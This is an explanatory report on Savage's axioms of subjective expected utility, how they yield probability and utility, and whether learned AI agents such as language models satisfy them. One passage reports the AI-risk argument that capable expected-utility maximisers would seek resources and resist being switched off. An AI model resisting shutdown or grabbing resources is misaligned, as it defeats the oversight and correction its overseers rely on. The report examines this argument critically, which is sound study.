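# Savage's Axioms of Subjective Expected Utility and Whether Learned AI Agents Satisfy Them

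## What Savage's theory is and why it is applied to AI agents

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of rational choice for agents who do not know how their options will turn out. Its best-known version is by Leonard Savage (1917–1971), an American mathematician and statistician. Savage (1972) laid down seven axioms about preference in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey them chooses as if it had a probability for every event and a numerical value, or utility, for every outcome, and always took an option with the highest expected utility. Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences, since the axioms mention neither.

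The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some people who study AI risk expect very capable systems to obey axioms of this kind. If they are right, we may be able to predict much about how such systems will behave before anyone builds them. But today's systems get their dispositions from training, and how closely those dispositions fit the axioms is an open question.

### States, acts and consequences

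Savage introduced his terms with the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already broken into a bowl, and the cook must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or waste it. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
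| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The two columns are states. A state is a full description of the facts the agent is uncertain about, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. For example, a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them.

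Each cell of the table holds a consequence, which is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect it cares about. Consequences need not be selfish or material. Savage's examples include health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. An act is a row of the table, or formally, a function *f* that assigns a consequence *f*(*s*) to each state *s*. In the first row, *f*(good) is a six-egg omelette and *f*(rotten) is no omelette and five ruined eggs.

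Savage's scheme can also represent uncertainty about an act's consequences and sequences of decisions. If a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage used four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He handled sequences of decisions by treating a whole plan as one act, such as "break the egg into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast". At the extreme, a person would choose one policy at the outset that covered the rest of their life in every detail. Savage thought that absurd, and said that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds" that leave out most distinctions, and admitted that he had no general rule for choosing them.

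The last element of the theory is preference. Roughly, an agent prefers *f* to *g* if it would take *f* when these were the only two acts on offer. An agent who is indifferent between them would take whichever one came with a small bonus. Savage thought it important that a person's preferences could be determined from their decisions, at least in principle, and he distrusted answers from introspection.

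### What the theorem delivers

Some invented numbers show what it is to maximise expected utility. Let a six-egg omelette be worth 1 to the cook, a five-egg omelette 0.8 and the ruined bowl 0. Washing a saucer costs 0.05, and throwing away a good egg costs 0.1. If *p* is the cook's probability that the sixth egg is good, the expected utilities are:

- break into bowl: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
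- break into saucer: *p* × 0.95 + (1 − *p*) × 0.75 = 0.75 + 0.2*p*
- throw away: *p* × 0.7 + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.1*p*

At *p* = 0.9 these come to 0.90, 0.93 and 0.71, so the cook reaches for the saucer. Once *p* rises above 15/16 the saucer is not worth the washing-up, and below 1/6 the egg is not worth opening. The general rule, for a finite number of states, is

*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

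where *P* is the agent's own probability, *u* its utility, and the sum runs over the states.

Savage's theorem starts from an agent's preferences and derives probabilities and utilities from them. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that a real cook would work the other way, forming a preference from how likely the egg is to be good and how tiresome the washing-up is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences that satisfy the axioms fix exactly one probability function. They also fix a utility function, up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The agent then weakly prefers one act to another exactly when the first act's expected utility is at least as high.

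The omelette choice alone cannot pin down the cook's probabilities and utilities. An onlooker who knows the utilities above and sees the cook choose the saucer can infer only that *p* lies between 1/6 and 15/16. Without knowing the utilities, the onlooker can infer even less, because a high probability of rot and a strong dislike of ruined omelettes can lead to the same choice. Savage obtained unique numbers by assuming preferences over a vast set of acts, many of which nobody could perform.

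An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. It can satisfy them without calculating anything, and the theorem doesn't describe its internal processes.

### Where the theory came from

The idea of maximising expected utility is much older than Savage's proof. Savage traced it to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, and Bernoulli asked whether the pauper would be foolish to sell it for 9,000. He concluded that people weigh what money is worth to them, and that each extra ducat is worth less as they grow richer. But he postulated that people maximise the expected value of this worth, without justifying why they should consider only the average and not also, for example, the spread of possible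 results.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences among lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If the person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, utilities found this way guarantee that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

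The method works only where the chances are known, and in most decisions outside a casino they are not. The textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage* describes two bets. One pays $5 if Duke University wins the year's college basketball final, and the other pays $10 if a fair die shows three or more. The die bet is a lottery with a 2/3 chance of winning. The basketball bet has no given probability, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory cannot compare the two until someone supplies one.

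Work on probability as a person's degree of belief had begun earlier. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, dates it to a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931 after his death. She also cites lectures that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave in Paris in 1935 and published in 1937. Both men connected belief with betting. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the connection with a game. John must name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain event happens, and Patrick then decides who buys and who sells. If John thinks the event has a probability of 0.25, any price other than $25 exposes him to a bad deal, so his price reveals his belief. This method works only if an extra dollar is always worth the same to John, so it has to assume how he values money before it can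 measure his probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead assumed the probabilities and derived utility from them.

Savage derived both probability and utility rather than assuming either. Ramsey had already sketched a joint derivation, and Savage wrote that Ramsey's essays closely resemble in spirit the first five chapters of his own book. Pawitan and Lee therefore undersell Ramsey when they group him with de Finetti among those who had a theory of probability but took utility as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey lacked a full proof. In *Savage, Leonard Jimmie* (2008), an entry in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Bruce Hill called Savage's version the most complete that anyone had yet developed.

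Savage meant the theory for statisticians. He hoped to justify the standard statistical methods of his day in terms of personal probability, but in the preface to the second edition he conceded that he had found no such justification for one method after another. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the result as a failed project in statistics that became a great success in economics. Economists came to define a rational agent as one that has probabilities for whatever it does not know, revises them by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) and maximises expected utility. Giocoli argues that this outcome was far from inevitable, which is some reason not to treat the theory as the definition of intelligence.

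### Norm, description and prediction

Savage distinguished two ways of reading an axiom, as a description and as a norm. Read as a description, an axiom is a claim about how people or animals decide. Savage called his theory crude and shallow in this role, useful in limited areas and often flagrantly wrong. Read as a norm, an axiom is a standard of consistency, like the rules of logic, which nobody revises just because people often make mistakes in logic. Savage wanted the axioms mainly as norms, to police his own decisions. To test a proposed axiom, he asked readers how they would react if they noticed themselves violating it. He reported that when he caught himself in an inconsistency, he felt uncomfortable and had no trouble changing one of the conflicting preferences.

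The claim that AI systems will satisfy the axioms is a prediction, and neither of Savage's readings of the axioms settles it. People's violations of the axioms do not refute it, since a machine might be more consistent than a person. The axioms' appeal as norms does not establish it, because a system can fall short of a standard that it would be rational to meet, and it may not react to its own inconsistencies as Savage did to his.

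The formalism is not restricted to human beings. Savage remarked that "person" could cover families, corporations or nations, and that the theory might fit them even better than individuals. But his ideal person makes no logical errors, and so is never uncertain about a mathematical question that calculation could settle, such as the ten-thousandth decimal of π. No machine with finite time and memory fully meets that standard. The prediction to consider is therefore that capable systems will come close to satisfying the axioms in the choices that matter.

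### From the axioms to the behaviour of AI systems

This report concerns learned agents, whose dispositions to choose come from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The main example is a language model. It first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or attempts whole tasks, and a scoring procedure rates the results. The scorer may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or a second model trained on human ratings. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers and actions more probable. With access to tools such as a command line or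 a web browser, the finished model can work through a long task on its own, choosing what to do at every step.

An older kind of chess program searches for moves that lead to high scores under a formula its programmers wrote for scoring positions. Anyone can read the formula to see what the program maximises. A language model has no such formula to read. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses a score to change the model's weights, but the finished model need not contain a copy of that score or aim at it.

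The argument that connects Savage's theorem with such systems has three steps.

1. Sufficiently capable agents will satisfy the axioms, or very nearly.
2. They can therefore be read as maximising the expected value of one utility function under one probability function.
3. Their behaviour can therefore be predicted from these two functions, even in situations that nobody has observed.

Savage's theorem shows only that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a probability function and a utility function can represent them. It gives no reason to think that a capable agent satisfies the axioms. People have argued for that separately, on the grounds that others might exploit an inconsistent agent and cause it losses, and that training pushes agents toward consistency. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict the agent's choices. The observer still has to learn at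 least roughly what the functions are, and they must stay the same between the choices observed and the choices predicted.

People who study AI risk care about this because many of their questions are about systems more capable than any they can test. For a wide range of goals, an agent does better with more money, computing power and influence, and worse if somebody switches it off. If the three steps hold, there is a case for expecting capable systems to seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever they value. A small omission in what they value could also be dangerous, since an agent that gives no weight to something will sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain in something it does value. If the steps fail, there might be capable agents whose choices do not serve any single goal, which could make them safer or only make them harder to predict.

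An observer has to infer a learned agent's preferences from its behavior. Suppose a coding agent has five working changes to a program and a sixth that may contain a bug. Like the cook, it has three options: merge the sixth change directly, try it in a test environment first, or discard it. If it runs the tests, it may consider a bug fairly likely, or it may consider a bug very unlikely but a broken program disastrous. Training may instead have given it a habit of running tests whenever they exist, regardless of how likely a bug is or how much harm it would do. An observer cannot distinguish these explanations from a single choice, so an experimenter has to vary the evidence of a bug and the harm a failure would cause, and see whether the choice changes.

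Even filling in the table is harder for an AI agent than for the cook. The consequences must include everything the agent cares about, and nobody knows beforehand whether a particular agent cares about delay, the user's approval or its score on a test. Asking the agent has limited value, because its answer is another output of the same training. This makes Savage's reliance on decisions rather than introspection attractive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, not just a pattern in them. A language model also usually produces its output by drawing at random from a range of probable continuations, so it can make different choices when asked the same question again. Experimenters have to repeat the question, reword it, and decide how lopsided the answers must be to count as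 a preference.

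## How the seven axioms yield a probability and a utility

A single choice cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values, so Savage compared choices that differ in only one respect. When two bets offer the same prize on different events, the agent's preference between them shows which event it thinks is more likely. Enough of these preferences determine the agent's probabilities, and its preferences among bets with known probabilities then show how much it values each consequence. The axioms ensure that these probabilities and values do not depend on which bets an observer uses.

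### The seven axioms

In the axioms below, *f*, *g* and *h* are acts, *x* and *y* are consequences, and *A*, *B* and *E* are events. The agent weakly prefers *f* to *g*, written *f* ≽ *g*, if it either prefers *f* (*f* ≻ *g*) or is indifferent (*f* ∼ *g*). A consequence also stands for the constant act that yields it in every state, so *x* ≽ *y* compares two consequences.

The act *fEh* has the consequences of *f* in the states in *E* and those of *h* in all other states. For example, *xAy* is a bet that gives *x* if *A* happens and *y* otherwise. "*f* ≽ *g* given *E*" means that *fEh* ≽ *gEh*. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event.

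The statements of P1 to P6 follow Abdellaoui and Wakker's *Savage for dummies and experts* (2020), and the statement of P7 follows Wakker's *Fishburn’s (1970) P7 Implies Savage’s (1954) P7* (2020).

- P1 (ordering): *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; and if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*. The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons combine into one ranking.
- P2 (sure-thing principle): *fEh* ≽ *gEh* if and only if *fEh′* ≽ *gEh′*. States in which two acts agree make no difference to which of them the agent prefers.
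- P3 (state-independence): if *E* is not null, then *xEf* ≽ *yEf* if and only if *x* ≽ *y*. The agent ranks consequences in the same order whichever event they depend on.
- P4 (independence of beliefs from prizes): if *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then *xAy* ≽ *xBy* if and only if *x′Ay′* ≽ *x′By′*. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5 (nontriviality): *x* ≻ *y* for some *x* and *y*. There is at least one consequence that the agent prefers to another.
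- P6 (small-event continuity): if *f* ≻ *g*, then for every *x* the states divide into finitely many events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ such that *xE*ᵢ*f* ≻ *g* and *f* ≻ *xE*ᵢ*g* for every *i*. A strict preference survives any change to either act on a sufficiently unlikely event.
- P7 (dominance): if *f* ≽ *g*(*s*) given *E* for every state *s* in *E*, then *f* ≽ *g* given *E*; and the same holds with ≼ in place of ≽. An act that is at least as good as every consequence of another act is at least as good as that act.

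P1 to P5 are necessary for subjective expected utility (SEU). That is, every agent that maximises SEU satisfies them, as long as its utility is not the same for all consequences. The formula for expected utility shows why. The difference between *U*(*fEh*) and *U*(*gEh*) is a sum over the states in *E* alone, because the contribution of *h* cancels, and this gives P2. Replacing *y* with *x* on *E* adds *P*(*E*) × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)], which is positive exactly when *x* is better and *E* has some probability, as in P3. For two bets with the same prize,

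*U*(*xAy*) − *U*(*xBy*) = [*P*(*A*) − *P*(*B*)] × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].

The second factor is positive for any prize worth having, so the preference depends only on which event is more probable, as in P4.

P6 is different because it requires the states to divide into ever smaller events. An agent betting on one roll of a die can maximise SEU and still violate P6, because a die has no event smaller than a single face. Suppes (1974) objected in *The Measurement of Belief* that structural axioms of this kind are not axioms of pure rationality. P7 matters for acts with infinitely many possible consequences, and an agent that maximises SEU over such acts satisfies it. P1 to P4 also have critics, but the derivation takes them as given.

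### From bets to a ranking of events

Savage introduced his measure of belief with the example of a person who holds a brown egg and a white egg. Experimenters ask the person to name one of the eggs, and pay a dollar if that egg turns out to be good. They also exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. A person who names the brown egg thinks it at least as likely to be good as the white one.

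P4 lets this work as a definition. If the person named the brown egg for a dollar and the white egg for a penny, we could not infer a stable opinion about the eggs from the bets. Savage admitted that people might think harder about a dollar than about a penny, and he set this aside by pretending that thinking takes no time or effort. P5 guarantees that there is some prize to bet for. We can therefore call *A* at least as likely as *B* when the agent weakly prefers *xAy* to *xBy*, for any *x* better than *y*.

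P2 makes this relation additive. The following bets on a three-horse race, from Pawitan and Lee, show how.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| on B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| on A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| on B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, the bets on A and on B both pay nothing, while the bets on "A or C" and on "B or C" both pay $100. Because the two bets in each pair pay the same if C wins, P2 requires the agent to prefer the bet on "A or C" to the bet on "B or C" exactly when it prefers the bet on A to the bet on B. Savage compared the extra $100 to a consolation prize, which should not affect anyone's guess. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) proves step by step the general rule that if *C* overlaps with neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* is at least as likely as *B* if and only if "*A*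 or *C*" is at least as likely as "*B* or *C*".

Savage called a relation of this kind a qualitative probability. It ranks all events and is additive in the sense just described. No event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks above the impossible event. P1 to P5 are enough to produce such a relation.

But they are not enough to produce numbers. Take five states *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and suppose that an agent thinks:

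- *a* more likely than "*b* or *d*"
- "*c* or *d*" more likely than "*a* or *b*"
- "*b* or *e*" more likely than "*a* or *d*"
- "*a*, *b* or *d*" more likely than "*c* or *e*"

If the states had probabilities that matched these judgements, adding the four inequalities would give 2*a* + 2*b* + *c* + 2*d* + *e* on both sides, so this number would have to be greater than itself. Yet judgements like these can form part of a qualitative probability. De Finetti had stressed the question of whether every qualitative probability on finitely many states has matching probabilities, and Savage left it open in 1954. In his second edition he reported that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had shown in 1959 that some do not.

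### From a ranking to numbers

P6 closes this gap. Applied to bets, it means that if *B* is more likely than *A*, the states can be divided into events so unlikely that adding any one of them to *A* still leaves it less likely than *B*. Savage defended this with the example of a coin. If you would rather bet on *B* than on *A* for the same prize, you could toss a coin so many times that you would still rather bet on *B* than on either *A* or any one particular sequence of heads and tails occurring. The coin need not be fair, as long as every long sequence is sufficiently unlikely.

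Savage then proved that any event splits into two equally likely halves. He first divided the event into two parts and a leftover, so that neither part was more likely than the other part and the leftover together. He moved more and more of the leftover into the two parts until what remained was too unlikely to matter. Repeated halving divides the set of all states into 2, then 4, then 8 equally likely events, and so on.

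These events work like the marks on a ruler. Suppose that the coding agent of the previous section satisfies all seven axioms, and let *E* be the event that its sixth change has no bug. The experimenter offers it bets on *E* and bets on various sequences of tosses of a coin that it considers fair. Four tosses give 16 equally likely sequences. If the agent thinks *E* at least as likely as ten of them together, but less likely than eleven, the probability of *E* lies between 10/16 and 11/16. More tosses narrow the range, as in this invented series of answers:

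| Tosses | Equally likely events | *E* is at least as likely as | *E* is less likely than | Range for *P*(*E*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 0.6250 to 0.6875 |
| 8 | 256 | 165 | 166 | 0.6445 to 0.6484 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,650 | 2,651 | 0.6470 to 0.6472 |

With *n* equally likely events, the range is 1/*n* wide, so as *n* grows the ranges narrow to a single number, *P*(*E*). No other probability function could match the agent's ranking. Any function that matches it must give each of the *n* events a probability of 1/*n*, so its value for *E* must lie in every one of these ranges.

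The numbers also add up as probabilities should. Suppose another event *F*, which cannot happen together with *E*, is at least as likely as three of the 16 sequences and less likely than four. Because the ranking is additive, "*E* or *F*" is at least as likely as 13 sequences and less likely than 15. The uncertainty about the sum is 2/16 here and 2/*n* in general, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Therefore *P*(*E* or *F*) = *P*(*E*) + *P*(*F*).

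Besides providing fine partitions, P6 ensures that two events have the same probability only if the agent thinks them equally likely. The mathematician Bernard Koopman would have objected to this. In an example that Savage discussed, a marksman shoots at a wall, and an ideal point on the bullet might strike an ideal line on the wall. A hit has probability zero but is possible, and Koopman would have insisted that it is more probable than an impossible event. Savage replied that he did not think it appropriate to suppose that anyone would distinctly rather stake a gain on hitting the line than on an impossible event. If the point were a dot and the line a band, however small, a hit would have a positive probability.

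### Finite additivity

Savage derived additivity only for finite numbers of mutually exclusive events. Most modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, under which the probabilities of an infinite sequence of such events add up to the probability that one of them happens.

A lottery over all the positive integers illustrates the difference. Under finite additivity, the lottery can be uniform: each number has probability 0, the even numbers have probability 1/2, and the multiples of 3 have probability 1/3. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities of the individual numbers would have to add up to 1, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0. Savage wrote that many people find such uniform lotteries natural. He knew of no argument that violating countable additivity is inconsistent or unreasonable, so he left it out of the postulates and treated it as a special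 hypothesis for particular problems.

Pawitan and Lee call this a serious loss, because an agent's probability for an event can then fall outside the range of the probabilities it would have after learning more. Suppose a number comes from one of two machines, and the agent gives each machine a probability of 1/2. Machine 1 produces the number *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, and Machine 2 is a uniform lottery over the integers. Whatever number appears, Machine 1 had a positive probability of producing it and Machine 2 had a probability of zero, so Bayes's rule makes the agent certain that it came from Machine 1. The agent knows in advance that any number will make it certain of Machine 1, yet it still gives Machine 1 a probability of only 1/2.

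An extra axiom can restore countable additivity. Abdellaoui and Wakker's version applies to any act better than the consequence *y* and any sequence of shrinking events with no state common to all of them. For every *x* better than *y*, the sequence must contain at least one event for which the act is still better than a bet that gives *x* on that event and *y* otherwise. Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that countable additivity is impossible in Savage's original setting, where every set of states counts as an event. Savage's alternative was to restrict the theory to a smaller, well-behaved collection of events.

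### From probabilities to utilities

With probabilities in place, Savage proved that an agent who satisfies P1 to P6 is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same finite set of consequences with the same probabilities, even if different events produce them. Such an act can therefore be treated as a gamble of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern studied, so Savage could use their method to derive utilities.

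For the coding agent, let the best consequence be a working program with all six changes, and the worst a broken program. We can set their utilities at 1 and 0, since the scale needs two arbitrary points. To find the utility of a working program with only five changes, the experimenter compares it with bets that give the best consequence on some of the 16 equally likely events and the worst on the others. If the agent is indifferent between the five-change program and a bet that gives the best consequence on ten events, the program's utility is 10/16, or 0.625, because that is the bet's expected utility. The experimenter can use finer events to measure utilities that fall between sixteenths. Savage showed that for every consequence between the best and the worst, exactly one probability makes the agent indifferent.

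The scale also extends beyond its two fixed points. Suppose another consequence is better than the six-change program, and the agent is indifferent between the six-change program for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the better consequence and a 0.2 chance of the broken program. If *v* is the utility of the better consequence, then 0.8*v* = 1, so *v* is 1.25.

It remains to show that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. Take the option of testing the sixth change first, and suppose that this takes an hour. The agent then ends up with six changes an hour late if *E* is true, and with five changes an hour late otherwise. Let these consequences have utilities of 0.95 and 0.55, and round *P*(*E*) to 0.647. The proof replaces each consequence with a gamble that the agent finds equally good:

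1. On *E*, replace "six changes, an hour late" with a gamble that pays the best consequence on 95% of *E* and the worst on the rest. This contributes 0.647 × 0.95 ≈ 0.615 to the probability of the best consequence.
2. Outside *E*, replace "five changes, an hour late" with a gamble that pays the best consequence on 55% of the remaining probability. This contributes 0.353 × 0.55 ≈ 0.194.
3. Testing first is now equivalent to a single gamble that pays the best consequence with probability 0.809 and the worst otherwise.

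P2 allows the first two steps, because a replacement on one event cannot affect preferences about what happens on another. P1 implies that the agent is also indifferent between the original act and the final gamble. The expected utility of testing first is 0.809. Merging at once gives the best consequence with probability 0.647, and discarding the change is equivalent to a gamble that gives it with probability 0.625. The three gambles have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of the better one, so the agent tests first.

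The argument assumes that a consequence has the same exchange rate against probability inside *E* as it has overall. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove this by taking a small event *E′* and dividing the states into many events as likely as *E′*, plus a less likely leftover. If the agent would exchange a consequence for a 90% chance of the best one within *E′*, it would do the same within each of the equally likely events, so the overall rate must also be close to 90%. The approximation becomes exact as the events shrink, and the result extends to large events because they are unions of small ones.

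### P7 and the limit on utility

P1 to P6 cover acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage also wanted to allow infinite sets because they make the theory easier to work with, even though finite sets might seem to be enough in practice, since an agent could round every quantity to some tiny unit. Geometry would likewise be very difficult to study if we assumed that space contains some enormous but finite number of points.

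Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, adapt an example of Savage's to show what can go wrong without P7. The states are the positive integers, with the uniform probability described earlier, and the consequences are also numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent dislikes consequence 1 and is indifferent among all the others when each is certain. But it values an act at the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that the consequence's number exceeds *n*, minus the probability of consequence 1. Let *f* yield consequence *s* in every state *s*, and let *g* do the same in even states but yield consequence 2 in odd states. The value of *f* is 1, that of *g* is 1/2, and that of every single consequence is 0 or less. So the agent prefers *g* to every consequence that *f* could yield but still prefers *f* to *g*, which P7 rules out.

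Together with the other axioms, P7 also makes utility bounded, which Savage had not foreseen. This means that the utilities of all consequences lie between two fixed numbers. Suppose utility had no upper limit. We could then choose consequences *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, each better than the last, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let *f* yield *x*ₙ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss *n*. The first toss contributes at least 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the expected utility, the second at least 1/4 × 4 = 1, and every later toss at least 1. For any given consequence, we can therefore construct a better act with finitely many consequences by stopping after enough tosses and replacing all later prizes with *x*₁. By P7 and P2, *f* is at least as good as this shortened act, so *f* is better than any single consequence.

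Now let *f′* be the same as *f*, except that it yields *x*₂ instead of *x*₁ if the first toss lands heads. This is an improvement on an event with probability 1/2, so P2 and P3 imply that *f′* ≻ *f*. But *f* is better than every consequence that *f′* could yield, so P7 implies that *f* ≽ *f′*. These two rankings contradict each other, so utility must have an upper limit. A mirror-image argument shows that it must also have a lower one. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of lives saved, without a cap, cannot satisfy all seven axioms.

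P1 to P6 already rule out infinitely good or infinitely bad consequences. If death were infinitely bad, no probability of it would be small enough to ignore, contrary to P6. Savage observed that anyone who would cross a street to greet a friend accepts a small risk of death, and so does not regard death as infinitely bad. But P1 to P6 still allow an endless series of consequences, each finitely good and each much better than the last. Only P7 excludes such a series.

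In 1954 Savage thought it reasonable to suppose that utility is bounded, but he did not want to assume it formally. Statisticians often make the penalty for a wrong estimate proportional to the square of the error, which has no upper limit, and he wanted to keep this as a convenient approximation. In a footnote to his second edition, he reported that he and Peter Fishburn had since discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates imply bounded utility.

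The conclusion that utility must be bounded depends on how the axioms treat infinite gambles, and other axioms avoid it. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, took probabilities as given and found axioms that cover some gambles with infinitely many consequences without requiring bounded utility, although every gamble they cover has a finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded* modifies Savage's own axioms. Every preference relation that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the modified ones, which allow unbounded utilities as well. Bounded utility is therefore a much less secure conclusion about rational agents in general than the expected-utility formula for finite gambles.

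### The theorem and its uniqueness claims

The complete theorem is as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there is a finitely additive probability *P*, defined for every event, and a bounded utility *u*, not the same for all consequences, such that

*f* ≽ *g* if and only if ∫ *u*(*f*(*s*)) d*P*(*s*) ≥ ∫ *u*(*g*(*s*)) d*P*(*s*).

With infinitely many states, the integral replaces a sum of probabilities times utilities. The probability is also infinitely divisible, so an event with probability 0.3 has parts with every probability from 0 to 0.3. Harju and colleagues credit Fishburn with proving that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for this representation.

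Only one probability function can play the role of *P*, at least if each consequence has the same utility in every state. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and its unit. If *u* represents the agent, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. For the coding agent, we could replace the utilities 0, 0.625 and 1 with 10, 72.5 and 110, where *a* is 100 and *b* is 10. We could not square them, because the five-change program would then have a utility of about 0.39, while an equally good gamble would have an expected utility of 0.625. The theorem fixes the ratios between differences in utility. For this agent, the difference between a broken program and one with five changes is 62.5% of the difference between a broken program and one with six. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary for each agent, the theorem gives no way to compare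 the strength of two agents' preferences.

### Which axioms the proof needs

For more than sixty years, textbooks presented the theorem with seven axioms. Then *Savage's P3 is Redundant* (Hartmann, 2020) showed that P3 follows from the others. *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 Is Redundant”* (Frahm and Hartmann, 2023) corrected the paper's wording of P5 and P6 and noted that the proof needs neither.

To see roughly why P3 is redundant, suppose that an agent prefers *x* to *y* overall but prefers *y* to *x* given some event *E*. By P2, the agent then prefers an act that yields *y* on *E* and *x* otherwise to the constant act *x*. But the new act's only consequences are *x* and *y*, and *x* is at least as good as both. By P7, *x* must then be at least as good as the new act, which is a contradiction. P3 is still needed as a separate axiom if the theory covers only acts with finitely many consequences,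 because such a theory normally omits P7.

Harju and colleagues proved that none of the other six axioms is redundant. For each one they constructed a preference relation that violates it and satisfies all the rest. Besides the example for P7 above, they used the following:

| Axiom violated | The agent's preferences | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | It prefers one act to another only if this cuts the probability of the worst consequence by more than 3/4. | It is indifferent to a cut from 1 to 1/2 and to a cut from 1/2 to 0, but not to a cut from 1 to 0. |
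| P2 | It maximises expected utility plus a bonus for predictability. | The value of an improvement depends on what happens in other states. |
| P4 | It values a middling consequence at 1 in odd-numbered states and at 2 in even-numbered ones. | It bets on "even" for a middling prize but is indifferent between "odd" and "even" for a large one. |
| P5 | It is indifferent among all acts. | No bet reveals anything. |
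| P6 | It considers only what happens in one particular state. | That state does not divide into less likely parts. |

The agent that violates P2 departs only mildly from the theory. It values the three kinds of consequence at 0, 2 and 5, and scores an act by adding its expected value to the probability of its most probable kind of consequence. Let *E* have probability 1/2. The first act yields the consequence worth 2 throughout *E*. The second yields the consequence worth 5 on a part of *E* with probability 0.2, and the consequence worth 0 on the rest, which has probability 0.3. If both acts yield the consequence worth 2 outside *E*, the first scores 3.0 and the second 2.5. If both yield the consequence worth 0 outside *E*, the scores are 1.5 and 1.8. The agent's preference reverses even though the only change is in states where the two acts agree. The agent has a complete and consistent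 ranking of all acts, and definite views about which events are more likely, but no expected-utility formula describes its choices.

### A shorter route that allows some finite cases

Savage first converted a problem without given probabilities into one with an event for every probability from 0 to 1, and then obtained utility by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. P6 is so strong because he needed this continuum of probabilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker instead replace consequences with equivalent gambles directly, as in the coding example. For acts with finitely many consequences, this lets them use two weaker conditions in place of P6.

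- Solvability: suppose that an act is worse than *g* if it yields *y* on the event *B*, and better than *g* if it yields *x* on *B* instead. Then *B* has some part such that yielding *x* on that part, and *y* on the rest of *B*, makes the act exactly as good as *g*.
- The Archimedean condition: there is no infinite sequence of equally likely events that exclude each other, unless those events are null.

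They prove that if solvability holds, an agent maximises SEU if and only if it satisfies P1 to P5 and the Archimedean condition. The probability and the utility are unique in the same sense as in Savage's theorem. The Archimedean condition is necessary for any probability to exist, since the probabilities of infinitely many disjoint events would add up to more than 1 if they were equal and positive. Solvability is therefore the only condition that an SEU maximiser could violate. Savage's axioms imply both solvability and the Archimedean condition, so his result for acts with finitely many consequences follows from theirs.

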